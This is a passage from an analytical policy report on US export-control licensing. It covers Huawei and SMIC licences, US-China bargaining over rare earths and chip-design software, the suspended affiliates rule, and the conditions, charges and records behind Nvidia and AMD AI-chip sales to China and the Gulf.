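Under the August rule, BIS would also review applications for foreign-made items case by case if the items could support telecommunications equipment only below the 5G level. Applications for anything else still faced a presumption of denial.

### The $61 billion in licences

Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, under Presidents Trump and Biden, BIS approved licences worth $61.4 billion for sales involving Huawei. The law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* lists 169 applications, of which BIS approved 113, returned 48 without action and denied two. In the same period, BIS approved 188 of 206 applications involving the chipmaker SMIC, worth $41.9 billion, and denied one.

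Representative Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the figures in October 2021 and called for more transparency and stricter enforcement. BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. BIS used "politicizing" to mean drawing public attention to licensing decisions, whereas critics were worried about officials' reasons for those decisions.

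BIS gave a fuller defence in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). A licence generally lasts four years and many exporters never use all of it, so $61 billion was closer to a ceiling on future sales than a measure of what Huawei received. Some of the goods would never reach Huawei. For example, a company selling test equipment to a foreign factory might need a licence because the factory would use it on parts for Huawei's products. The approved items included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors that Chinese buyers could easily get elsewhere.

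The longer record gives this defence some support. From 2018 to 2023 BIS approved about two-thirds of applications involving listed Chinese organisations, but these accounted for only 38% of the total value. It denied, revoked or returned the rest. (The 38% may make officials look stricter than they were, because a company can correct a returned application and file it again.)

Furniture is not a typical example, though. According to Foley Hoag, BIS had acknowledged that chips made up nearly half of the items in the two least restricted categories. Before 2023, officials had also approved some items for 4G phones, recent versions of Wi-Fi and cloud computing, according to International Trade Insights (2023). Whether such sales were low-risk depends on what the government feared. A 4G chip does little to help Huawei build 5G networks, but profits from 4G phones can pay for research into more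 advanced products, a danger that a product-by-product review can miss.

BIS also argued that blocking American sales achieves little when a buyer can get comparable goods elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for touchscreen sensors but weaker for chips that foreign factories make with American tools, because the 2020 rule had also brought many of those chips under American control. The remaining competition came from suppliers that the rule could not reach, especially those in China.

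As SMIC's case shows, a narrow rule can lead to high approval rates without any bargain between governments. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it reserved its strictest treatment for tools "uniquely capable" of making the advanced generations of chips labelled 10 nanometres or below. McCaul had warned that this wording would restrict little, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024). Many tools can make both older and newer chips, so few are uniquely capable of making the newer ones. SMIC's suppliers had a higher approval rate than Huawei's, even though Trump had made no comparable public offer to include SMIC in a trade deal.

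### The later reversal on Huawei

The Biden administration eventually withdrew part of the allowance. By early 2023 BIS had reportedly stopped granting new licences for Huawei, but in March the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) complained that BIS still appeared to deny "few if any" applications. BIS replied in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), which covered licensing for listed Chinese companies in early 2022. BIS said the approvals were mainly for low-technology items and that the Defense, State and Energy departments had taken part in every review.

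In May 2024 the US government revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei, according to people cited in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* (Alper, Potkin and Shepardson, 2024). Commerce confirmed revoking some licences but did not name the companies. A month earlier Huawei had released a laptop with an Intel processor and AI features, and Republicans in Congress had criticised Commerce for allowing the sale. China called the revocations unnecessary and excessive, according to Fox Business' *US blocks some Intel, Qualcomm exports to China over Beijing's objections*.

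China had offered nothing that would explain this change, so it was not a trade between governments. Pressure from Congress may have influenced it, which would make the tightening partly political. But officials also had new evidence about Huawei, which had surprised many observers in 2023 with a phone containing an advanced chip made by SMIC. That evidence could reasonably have made a reviewer less willing to help Huawei's consumer business.

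### Chip-design software and rare earths in 2025

China also used export licences to bargain. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. These metals go into electric motors, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Its commerce ministry said the controls protected national security, followed international practice and did not target any country.

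The security reason for the controls was plausible, since missiles and fighter aircraft use these magnets. But the controls gave China leverage mainly because civilian factories needed the magnets too. Officials issued licences slowly, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production for lack of parts. Licensing suits this kind of pressure better than a ban, because officials can adjust the pressure by changing how fast they process applications, without announcing a new policy.

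American officials accused China of breaking a tariff truce the two governments had reached in May. Late that month BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, that they now needed licences for sales to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test chips with billions of components, so losing access to it could hold back much of China's chip industry. BIS imposed the requirement by letter instead of publishing a rule. Commerce said it was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China.

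The software requirement was also retaliation. After the two sides agreed on a framework in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States would remove its "countermeasures" once China delivered rare earths. BIS withdrew the requirement in early July, about six weeks after imposing it. Over roughly the same period, it imposed and then dropped a licence requirement for shipments to China of ethane, a gas used to make plastics. It had told one ethane exporter that the shipments posed an unacceptable risk of military use.

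Either the software posed a serious military risk in May and the government gave up some protection in July to get minerals, or it posed no such risk and officials had described a trade measure as a security measure. A more favourable explanation is that the risk might have been large enough to justify losing some software sales but not the supply of rare earths. Officials could have defended that judgement openly, but they would have had to admit that the danger from the software was unchanged and that they had given way because the control now threatened the supply of rare earths.

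### The affiliates rule and the truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published its affiliates rule, which was meant to close a gap in the Entity List. The list's restrictions covered only the companies it named, so a listed company might buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS had dealt with this problem at Huawei by naming more than 150 affiliates in three batches. The new rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations.

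China responded on 9 October by announcing controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. The controls on foreign-made goods resembled the American rule on foreign-made chips for Huawei. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, the two governments agreed to a truce. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year and cut some tariffs, while China would suspend its October controls for a year and buy American soybeans. China kept the licensing system it had created in April, so it could slow shipments again.

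The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). BIS gave no reason and said it had not considered the public comments already submitted on the affiliates rule. The headline of DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce.

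On the day BIS's extension took effect, China announced two-month extensions to two suspensions of its own. The first suspends an April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). While the ban is suspended, Chinese exporters may apply for licences to supply these organisations, and the commerce ministry approves applications that meet its requirements. The second suspends measures that barred 11 organisations from trade and new investment, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

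The Chinese ministry said that both extensions implemented an understanding reached in the latest round of trade talks. The negotiators had met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The matching periods strongly suggest that the American extension came from the same talks. China was more open than BIS about the connection, so its decision to relax the controls was less politicized in the sense used here, whatever its reasons for imposing them.

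### What had changed when officials acted

The table compares the main decisions with the public evidence about risk at the time.

| Date | Decision | Official reason | Change in security facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | BIS bans exports to ZTE | ZTE lied about disciplining staff | Officials had discovered the false statements |
| July 2018 | BIS lifts the ban | Penalties and monitoring would protect security | ZTE accepted monitors and new leaders, after Trump had called for a deal |
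| May 2019 | BIS lists Huawei | Alleged sanctions violations and deception | Prosecutors had brought new charges |
| June 2019 | Trump promises to allow sales to Huawei | American suppliers wanted to sell | None announced |
| August 2020 | BIS tightens controls on foreign-made goods for Huawei | Huawei could still obtain items based on American technology | Commenters had identified gaps in the earlier rule |
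| May 2024 | Commerce revokes some Huawei licences | National security | Huawei had released more advanced products |
| May 2025 | BIS restricts chip-design software | A review of strategic exports | None announced |
| July 2025 | BIS lifts the software restrictions | The trade framework with China | None announced |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the affiliates rule | Listed companies could buy through subsidiaries | The gap was already well known |
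| November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule | The trade truce | None announced |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension | None given in the rule | None announced |

Officials usually tightened controls when they had new information about a company and relaxed them when they had a new trade arrangement. The software restrictions are the clearest exception, because officials imposed them during a trade dispute without citing any new danger. The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because the table covers famous cases, which are more likely than ordinary ones to involve presidents, and because governments may have had intelligence they did not publish.

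### Bargaining as a legitimate use of controls

Supporters of bargaining can point out that a target has no reason to behave better if no concession could lift the control. ZTE accepted monitors to get the ban lifted. The law also allows officials to use export controls for foreign policy, so a president who trades one for a diplomatic gain is not necessarily misusing the power. Restoring the supply of rare earths was partly a security goal, since American weapons manufacturers need magnets made from them.

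These arguments are strongest where the concession reduces the original risk, as ZTE's monitors did, and weaker for the affiliates rule. BIS had adopted that rule because listed companies could use subsidiaries to avoid controls, and China did not agree to stop them. Suspending the rule reopened that route for at least fourteen months. A defender would have to argue that access to rare earths was worth the added risk. It may have been, but BIS did not make that case when it extended the suspension.

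Bargaining over controls also affects how governments and companies respond to later ones. After the software restrictions lasted only six weeks, Chinese officials had reason to treat the next American control as an opening offer and prepare something to exchange for it. Allied governments may hesitate to make their own companies give up sales for a restriction that Washington might soon trade away. Exporters cannot tell whether it is worth building systems to trace every customer's ownership, because the affiliates rule may return in January or disappear again.

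Even so, the United States has not treated every control as negotiable. Huawei remained on the Entity List long after Trump first suggested including it in a trade deal. In November 2026, six days after the extended suspension of the affiliates rule took effect, BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule is meant to stop users from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The administration was willing to impose that restriction while still trying to preserve the truce.

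## AI chips for China and the Gulf: a changed review standard and a charge for approval

In the bargains over ZTE and rare earths, the United States relaxed export controls in return for concessions from another government. With AI chips, it also asked for money. It sought a share of companies' revenue from sales to China, and it approved sales to Gulf states that had promised to invest in the United States. A charge could harm security by leading officials to approve a sale they would otherwise refuse, because the payment does not change what the buyer can do with the chips. It does no harm to security if officials would have approved the sale without it.

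### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls in October 2023. The chip had far less processing power than Nvidia's best products, which kept it within the legal limits, but it had fast memory, which is especially useful for running trained models. Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Officials said Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer or divert it to one. Nvidia warned investors the requirement could cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

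In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had included the chips in its trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and that selling Chinese developers a chip well below Nvidia's best would keep them dependent on American technology. Neither reason addressed the supercomputer risk that officials had cited three months earlier.

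In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. He also called the H20 obsolete. If it was, officials could have licensed it without a charge, and the charge did not make the chip safer to export in any case.

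Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected to receive 15% under the agreement but had published no rule requiring it. Little money was at stake by then, because Chinese authorities had questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 and the January rule

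In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure used in American rules, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400.

The January 2026 rule made chips eligible for case-by-case review if they scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as another eligible chip, falls just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two existing products. That is a practical way to write a rule, but it suggests officials did not start by deciding how much computing power would be too dangerous.

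On 19 December, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). It applied before the rule came out, while the presumption of denial was still in force, so it evidently expected the president's promise to matter more than the published standard.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the new rule's "primary direct benefit" was improving national security, which exempted the rule from one of the administration's general orders on regulation. The bureau said controlled sales would help preserve American leadership in AI. It also expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when officials do not start out inclined to refuse.

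An applicant must make nine certifications to qualify for case-by-case review, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Some of them, such as those on American orders and factory capacity, protect American buyers.

The volume cap is half of American shipments, which Covington explains are counted from when the exporter began selling the chip commercially for American use. A chip with years of American sales therefore starts with a large allowance. The cap helps preserve an American lead in that chip, but it only weakly limits how much computing power China obtains, because the allowance grows whenever American companies buy more.

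The testing requirement addresses a narrower risk: that an exporter might ship a more powerful chip than the one it described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale, and it chooses which chips to test. The test should catch a mislabelled product, but it cannot detect a buyer who plans to pass the chips to an army.

The rule relies on customer screening and remote-access safeguards to deal with that buyer. The applicant must describe how the recipient will screen its customers and physically protect the chips. A recipient that rents out computing power must not give prohibited users remote access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them. It also must not transfer a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to anyone outside the licence. These conditions could reduce the risk considerably if Chinese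 companies follow them, but American officials would struggle to check compliance inside a data centre in China.

An applicant can also obtain case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before export. BIS can still refuse the licence, and it says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications. But officials can then begin a favourable review before they have seen the evidence that is supposed to justify it.

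The rule treats a Chinese company's foreign data centres more strictly than its domestic ones. An H200 for a company's data centre in Beijing can receive case-by-case review, while the same chip for its data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. The risk of military use does not easily explain the difference, since the Chinese government has more control over a data centre at home. Officials may have worried about smuggling through third countries.

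Chinese buyers apparently helped draft some of the conditions. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter told the committee that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him proposed security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter said he passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits into one position, and presented it to American officials on a call that Kessler had asked him to join.

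The committee's headline claim that "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the conditions may overstate what happened. Regulators often ask companies whether a requirement is workable, and it is unclear from the account which edits, if any, BIS accepted. But BIS published the January rule without inviting public comment, so the buyers the rule was meant to restrain may have had a better chance to influence its terms than independent security experts did.

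### How an import tariff collects the payment

The government collects its 25% as a tariff, which the importer owes when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan and could ordinarily be shipped straight from Asia to a Chinese customer. The January rule, however, offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Exports from any other country still face a presumption of denial, so the chips must enter the United States first.

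The tariff comes from the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, which Trump signed the day before the rule took effect. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, and government bodies. According to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced* (2026), the tariff applies to chips "not intended for use in the United States". The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

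The stated purpose of the proclamation, which does not mention China, is to make the United States less dependent on foreign chips, since the country fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. A tariff that exempts nearly every American use will do little to achieve this. The administration says the tariff is only the first phase. Broader tariffs might follow trade negotiations, and imposing them immediately could have slowed the construction of American data centres. That explains the exemptions, but not why officials wanted to tax the few chips that American customers would not use.

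BIS could have accepted samples sent to an American laboratory while the rest of the shipment went directly from Taiwan to China, so testing alone did not require bringing every chip through the United States. This route may have some security value, because customs officers can count the shipment and the laboratory can choose its sample from the whole batch. It also lets the government tax the whole shipment.

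### The legal dispute over the charge

The first legal question is whether the payment violates the 2018 export control act's ban on application fees. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may let the government collect its share without violating the ban. Customs officers collect the tariff under a separate trade law, and the importer owes it even if BIS never grants a licence. Critics can answer that a company would have little reason to bring chips bound for China into the United States except to get permission to export them. The 15% share was harder to defend because Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it directly in return for licences, not through a tariff.

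The charge also raises a constitutional question. Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has enforced this clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the tax did not single out exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it rejected a harbour charge on exports because the charge depended on the value of the cargo, which was a poor measure of the harbour services each exporter used.

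The 15% share looks vulnerable under both decisions. It applied only to exports, and it rose with a company's revenue rather than with the cost of reviewing its applications. The government could reply that it imposed no tax because the companies agreed to pay. But they could not sell the chips without a licence, so their agreement is weak evidence that the payment was voluntary.

The tariff is easier to defend because importers owe it when the chips arrive, and Congress has authorised the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. But nearly all American uses are exempt and re-exported chips get no refund, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the United States on their way abroad. A challenger would argue that this makes it a charge on exports, whatever it is called. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, particularly for goods made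 in another country.

The question of whether the charge is lawful may never reach a court. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest grounds to sue, since they would bear the charge, but they also need BIS to approve their future applications, so they may prefer to pay an unlawful charge and keep selling. The people who object most strongly, such as those worried about Chinese military power, would struggle to show that the charge itself had injured them.

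### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of companies' applications to sell chips to China. The companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 in 21 applications, J News Network reported. The approvals were for the H200 and the MI325X and covered December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

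BIS therefore approved about a quarter of the chips that companies requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That reading is reasonable, but the volume cap could also explain the partial approval. To export all the approved chips, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped roughly 1.76 million of the same models for American use, or nearly 6.9 million to export all the requested ones. Officials might have cut the requests because of the cap, without finding anything wrong with the buyers. Companies may also have asked for more than they needed because they expected a partial approval.

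All four named buyers were on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together accounted for about 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences with little scrutiny. Inquisitr also cited a Bloomberg Law report that some recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. If so, officials could not have taken those listings into account, although they may have had access to the same evidence about the companies.

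This explanation does not cover Tencent, which the Pentagon had put on its list in January 2025. The list mainly restricts business with the Pentagon and does not forbid exports, so BIS could lawfully approve the sale. A company can also support China's defence industry without intending to use a particular set of chips for military work. Still, the Pentagon had publicly linked Tencent to the Chinese military before BIS approved 150,000 chips for it, and BIS has not publicly explained how it resolved that difference.

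The records also raised concern about who would handle the chips. Nvidia's applications listed two Chinese firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that the firms' offices were empty and that they had ties to companies under national security sanctions. Every application from Nvidia and AMD nevertheless listed the risk of diversion as low, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In the committee's account of his interview, Teter confirmed that Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to use the two firms and questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

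Nvidia said its shipments were legal and authorised, and that BIS had imposed strict conditions during a review lasting more than half a year. BIS said several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Neither firm replied to CNBC's request for comment. Mast said only that it would be serious "if" BIS had approved sales to them. The charge that officials missed a smuggling risk therefore remains unproven. But if Teter meant that diversion within China was unimportant, that would undermine the case for the rule's screening conditions, which assume that it matters which Chinese organisation gets the chips.

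### Approval without shipment

As of 11 May, the records listed the approved licences as "approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", according to J News Network. The same month, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers and negligible deliveries.

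Beijing was one reason for the delay. In January the Chinese government reportedly told several companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research, according to Covington. In November Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, still cited the lack of import permission to explain the limited sales. Chinese buyers therefore needed Beijing's permission as well as an American licence.

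Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on an earnings call that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Reuters reported. If each chip sold for around $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, or less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. The 25% tariff on them would have been about $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price.

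Kress then said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips. The company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next quarterly forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The halt came during intense scrutiny in Washington, so Beijing's reluctance is only one possible cause. The licences still authorised exports, so the small number of deliveries reflects Chinese policy and Nvidia's choices more than the care BIS took in approving the licences.

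### From country tiers to negotiated deals

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have rationed advanced chips more uniformly by requiring licences worldwide and sorting countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips largely without limits. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world was in a middle tier, where each country could import chips with roughly the combined processing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the H200's predecessor, through 2027. Trusted data-centre operators could import more if they met security conditions, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's quota.

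Officials made diplomatic judgements when they drew up these tiers. They put Poland and Switzerland in the middle tier and the Netherlands in the top one, and they also meant the quotas to keep most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries. But the criteria were public, and a country could work out its basic allowance without negotiating. The chips approved for China in 2026 had, in total, more than 17 times the processing power of a middle-tier country's basic quota, even though the Diffusion Rule had placed China in the most restricted tier.

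BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden companies with new requirements, stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These were serious objections, and Nvidia and other technology companies had made similar ones. BIS promised a replacement but had not issued one by 5 June 2026, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

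The old requirements stayed in the published regulations. In May 2026 GAO found that BIS's announcement was a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. GAO cannot force BIS to enforce the requirements, so the finding had little practical effect. But exporters could no longer tell from the regulations which sales needed a licence, and BIS had to clarify at the end of May that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed one.

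BIS also continued to require licences for three groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Washington could therefore offer licences when Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025. During the visit, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and promised to strengthen its protections against diversion.

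In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved the first Nvidia chips under the agreement after the Emirates made plans to match the sales dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. The following month Commerce authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Commerce said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements. The approvals came during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, who raised his country's pledge of investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion.

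American officials had long worried about G42's ties to China. Security conditions such as audits, reporting and American-run data centres could lower the chance of chips or computing power reaching Chinese users, but money spent on a data centre in Texas does not directly lower it. Supporters can reply that large investments give a foreign government more to lose if it breaks its promises, and that more American data centres help preserve America's lead. The first effect is real but indirect, and officials could achieve it more reliably by making part of the investment forfeit after a violation.

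Under the definition used here, the investment terms are less clearly politicized than a disguised trade would be, because the governments announced much of the bargain. But if Bloomberg's account is right, an Emirati company could meet every security condition for a licence and still wait for its chips because its government had not yet arranged enough investment. A company refused a licence for that reason would have no published standard to meet.

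The link between investment and licences in the Gulf came from negotiated agreements, not from a published rule that any country could use. None of the H200 rule's nine certifications requires a foreign government to invest in the United States. The January tariff proclamation mentions investment only as a possible way for chip companies to earn relief from future, broader tariffs. In March 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering a general export rule that would make the largest purchases, of 200,000 chips or more, depend on investment in American AI or security guarantees. Commerce withdrew a draft rule on AI chip exports later that month.

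### Whether sales keep China dependent

The administration's main security argument for selling to China is that American chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips use its software, and moving those programs to a Huawei chip takes time and money. Sales to China also give Nvidia revenue for research and deny that revenue to Huawei. On this view, a strict ban would give Huawei a protected market in which to improve its products, and Chinese companies might eventually compete with American ones worldwide.

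Critics reply that China benefits from the chips immediately, while the dependence may never develop. Chinese companies can use H200s to train better models and serve more customers, and some of those models may help the Chinese military. Meanwhile, Beijing can keep supporting Huawei. If Huawei can already sell every advanced chip it is able to make, each H200 adds to China's total computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

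The case for selling probably depends most on whether Chinese factories have spare capacity. If they do, American sales could displace domestic ones and slow Huawei's growth. If production is the bottleneck, as export controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to ensure, selling H200s relieves the shortage those controls create. The answer may change as Chinese factories expand, so an argument for selling in one year may not hold in the next.

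Beijing's response weakens the dependence argument. A government that controls imports can admit foreign chips when its companies need them most and exclude them once domestic products are good enough. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, acknowledged the difficulty when he said China was "rejecting" the H200. Sacks had been among the strongest defenders of selling chips abroad.

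The policy is also in tension with itself, because deep dependence would require large sales of good chips, while the volume cap and the exclusion of Blackwell are meant to limit how many chips are sold and how powerful they are. Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. If so, they added little to Chinese capability and cannot have created much dependence.

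### Changes to the risk and changes to the price

| Change | Effect on the security risk | Effect on the price of approval |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Reduced Chinese access to the chip | None |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Restored that access | None, though it formed part of a trade deal |
| 15% revenue share, August 2025 | None directly | Added a charge |
| Case-by-case review for the H200, January 2026 | Gave Chinese buyers possible access to a much stronger chip | None |
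| Customer screening and remote-access safeguards | Reduce misuse if recipients comply | Add compliance costs |
| Testing by an American laboratory | Reduces the chance of mislabelled chips | Adds the cost of the test |
| American supply conditions and volume cap | Limit exports relative to American sales | None directly |
| Exports only from the United States, with a 25% tariff | Make shipments somewhat easier to inspect | Add a charge |
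| Security conditions on Gulf sales | Reduce the chance of diversion | Add compliance costs |
| Gulf investment in the United States | Little direct effect | Added an investment commitment |

The new review standard for the H200 changed the risk most, and the tariff did nothing to offset that change. The screening, testing and volume conditions offset part of it, so the January rule was not purely a sale of permission. BIS could have imposed all of those conditions without the tariff.

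A charge can affect security indirectly. By raising prices, it may reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies buy, although a customer short of computing power may simply pay more. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. On 100,000 chips valued at $30,000 each, the tariff would bring in $750 million, which the Treasury would lose if BIS refused the licences. BIS does not keep the money, so the officials reviewing the applications have no direct stake in it. But the president and cabinet members who set the review standard must also find revenue for the government, and they can now see how much of it each refusal would lose.

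## Delay, haste and overruled agencies inside the Commerce Department

BIS officials can block an export by leaving the license application pending. The exporter cannot ship while it waits, and a customer with a factory to open will eventually buy from someone else. The result is the same as a refusal, except that BIS has given no reasons and the company has nothing to appeal. Delay has the opposite effect with the Entity List. Exporters can often keep selling to a suspect company until BIS lists it, so putting off the listing lets the trade continue.

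Rushing an application can also decide its outcome, because other departments need time to study the buyer and press their objections. Officials who control the pace can therefore favour an exporter in two ways, by hurrying its applications and by delaying action against its customers. Critics accuse senior Commerce officials of doing both for Nvidia, but the department disputes parts of that account.

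### The backlog of 2025

In early August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications had stalled. One American official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. Other sources blamed turmoil at BIS. They said that experts had left through buyouts and resignations, and that communication with companies had suffered under Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau.

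BIS's average processing time rose by only two days in 2025, after a much larger increase before Kessler took office. But the average leaves out pending applications, so it can stay steady while the backlog grows if the bureau completes easy cases and sets hard ones aside.

The backlog probably had several causes. The licensing office had almost the same number of funded positions as a decade earlier, so it had little spare capacity when experienced people left. Trade talks with China also left staff unsure which policy they would have to apply. The 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews further, but it began in October, too late to explain a backlog in August. BIS defends its tougher approach as an end to "rubber-stamping", which could justify more refusals but is a poor reason to leave companies without an answer.

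Even an accidental backlog gives power to whoever chooses which applications move first. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised licences for its H20 chip, yet BIS had issued none by the end of the month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump at the White House on 6 August, and the Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing the licences two days later. The 15% revenue share became public that weekend. A staff shortage could explain the three-week wait, but it would not explain why BIS began issuing licences just after that meeting.

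### Pressure to approve H200 sales

In November 2026, The Information reported, citing three sources, that Kessler had rushed his staff over Nvidia's H200. Two of the sources said that he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

The chair of the Operating Committee may overrule other departments, subject to appeal, so doing so is not in itself a breach of procedure. The two sources' account doesn't establish whether the chair heard the objections and disagreed, as the procedure allows, or whether Kessler had decided the outcome beforehand, which would have made the review a formality.

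It also matters what the departments objected to. The president had already settled whether to sell H200s to China at all when he changed the policy, so Kessler could reasonably tell staff to stop reopening that question. But the new rule still required officials to judge each buyer, so the same reasoning would not justify dismissing an objection that a particular buyer had ties to the Chinese military. BIS has replied only that several agencies take part in licensing decisions.

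The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released offer some indirect evidence of speed. If Nvidia and AMD applied only after Trump's announcement on 8 December, BIS approved all 21 applications in those records within about five months. In the CSIS survey, companies that sold mainly to China reported a median wait of seven months. The survey was small, though, and Nvidia says its review lasted more than half a year. Presidential interest could also have moved the H200 cases up the queue without making the reviews less careful.

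### The Megaspeed inquiry

Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of sending Nvidia chips to China. Trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) show that it spent at least $4.8 billion on equipment containing Nvidia technology from June 2024 to February 2026. American officials also believe that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges.

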